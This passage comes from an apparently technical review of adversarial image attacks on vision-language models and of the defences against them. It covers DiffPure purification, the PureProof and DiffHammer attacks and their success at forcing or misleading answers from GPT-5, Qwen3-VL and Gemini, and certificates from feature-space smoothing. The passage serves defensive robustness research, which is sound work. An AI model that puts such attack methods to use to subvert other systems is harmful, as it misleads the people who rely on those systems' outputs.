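| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DiffPure | 11.0% | 73.0% |

Attacks that ignored purification never produced the attacker's chosen answer. A version of DiffHammer adapted to vision-language models also had a 0% success rate at this on GPT-5, but it misled the model 29.0% of the time. DiffPure therefore still prevents most attempts to control the exact answer, but it often fails to keep the answer correct. In an example from *PureProof*, GPT-5 describes a picture of a chameleon on a leaf as a bathroom sink, even after purification.

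In these tests, DiffPure used the same diffusion model as the attack, which makes the attack less of a black-box attack than it sounds. But the shared model can't fully explain the attack's success, because the attack worked better on Qwen3-VL behind LM, which uses a different diffusion model, than behind DiffPure.

*PureProof* also outperformed an attack adapted from DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues' code for exact gradients. On Qwen3-VL defended by DiffPure, the similarity between the model's answer and the target text was 0.449 for PureProof and 0.363 for the adapted attack. Both attacks were computed on substitute models and transferred, so the result doesn't show that exact gradients are worse when the attacker knows the whole system.

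### Certifying a representation

Ordinary randomized smoothing certifies a label, but a vision-language model outputs text. Seferis and colleagues therefore certify a yes-or-no judgment about the output, such as whether it is harmful. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead certify the feature vector, which is the list of numbers that the image encoder passes to the language model.

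They measure the change in this vector with cosine similarity. Let f be the encoder, scaled so that its output always has length 1. The smoothed encoder f̂ returns the average of f over many noisy copies of the image. The certificate depends on how stable the original encoder is under noise:

S = ½ · ( 1 + average of cos( f(x + noise), f(x) ) )

For any altered image x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, they prove that

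cos( f̂(x′), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

as long as the right-hand side is positive. This is the bound from the smoothing theorem with an average similarity in place of a label's probability. If the average similarity under noise is 0.9, for example, then S is 0.95. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

Ordinary encoders are not stable enough under noise for this to be useful. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoiser before the encoder and a second network after it to correct the features, without retraining the encoder. The denoiser has about 10 million parameters and is not a diffusion model. They train it for both accurate reconstruction and stable features, much like Salman and colleagues' combination of squared error and stability.

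The next table shows the share of images whose similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5, for two encoders at σ = 0.5. The test used 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CLIP with added networks | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| SigLIP 2 | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.13 |
| SigLIP 2 with added networks | 98.1% | 56.4% | 2.3% | 0.51 |

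A similarity above 0.5 doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the certificate covers only the features, not what the language model does with them. In one of Xia and colleagues' captioning tests, an adversarially trained encoder without smoothing kept an average similarity of 0.67 under attack, but only 21% of the captions were correct.

When a system chooses the label or caption whose vector is most similar to the image's, its choice can't change if the guaranteed similarity is above a threshold. This threshold is lower when the chosen label or caption is clearly more similar to the image than the others are. For classification with 50 classes at radius 0.5, this method certified 81.3% of images with SigLIP 2, compared with 80.9% for ordinary smoothing. These figures aren't comparable with Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, which is for 1,000 classes.

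Choosing a caption is harder because many captions are nearly alike. With SigLIP 2 and σ = 0.25, the system chose a correct caption for 67.7% of images without an attack, and Xia and colleagues report certifying 20.6% at radius 0.25 and 16.0% at radius 0.5. The 16.0% figure is hard to reconcile with their feature results, where no ImageNet image had a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 at the same noise level and radius. Keeping the right caption should require a higher similarity than that. The captioned images come from another dataset, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference.

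They also compute these radii directly from the estimated S, but use a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing. Without a similar allowance for sampling error, some of the feature certificates may be slightly too large.

Xia and colleagues tested the robustness of full vision-language models by attacking them with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Smoothing, which averaged eight noisy copies per image, raised LLaVA-1.5's classification accuracy from 8.2% to 84.8% under one attack and from 3.8% to 87.2% under another. On a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation within this budget can have an ℓ2 length of 24, about 90 times the average radius certified for CLIP at the same noise level, so the certificates don't explain this robustness. The attackers had access to the encoder and the added networks, but they used the attacks' original settings. Attacks designed for the smoothed encoder could lower these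 accuracies.
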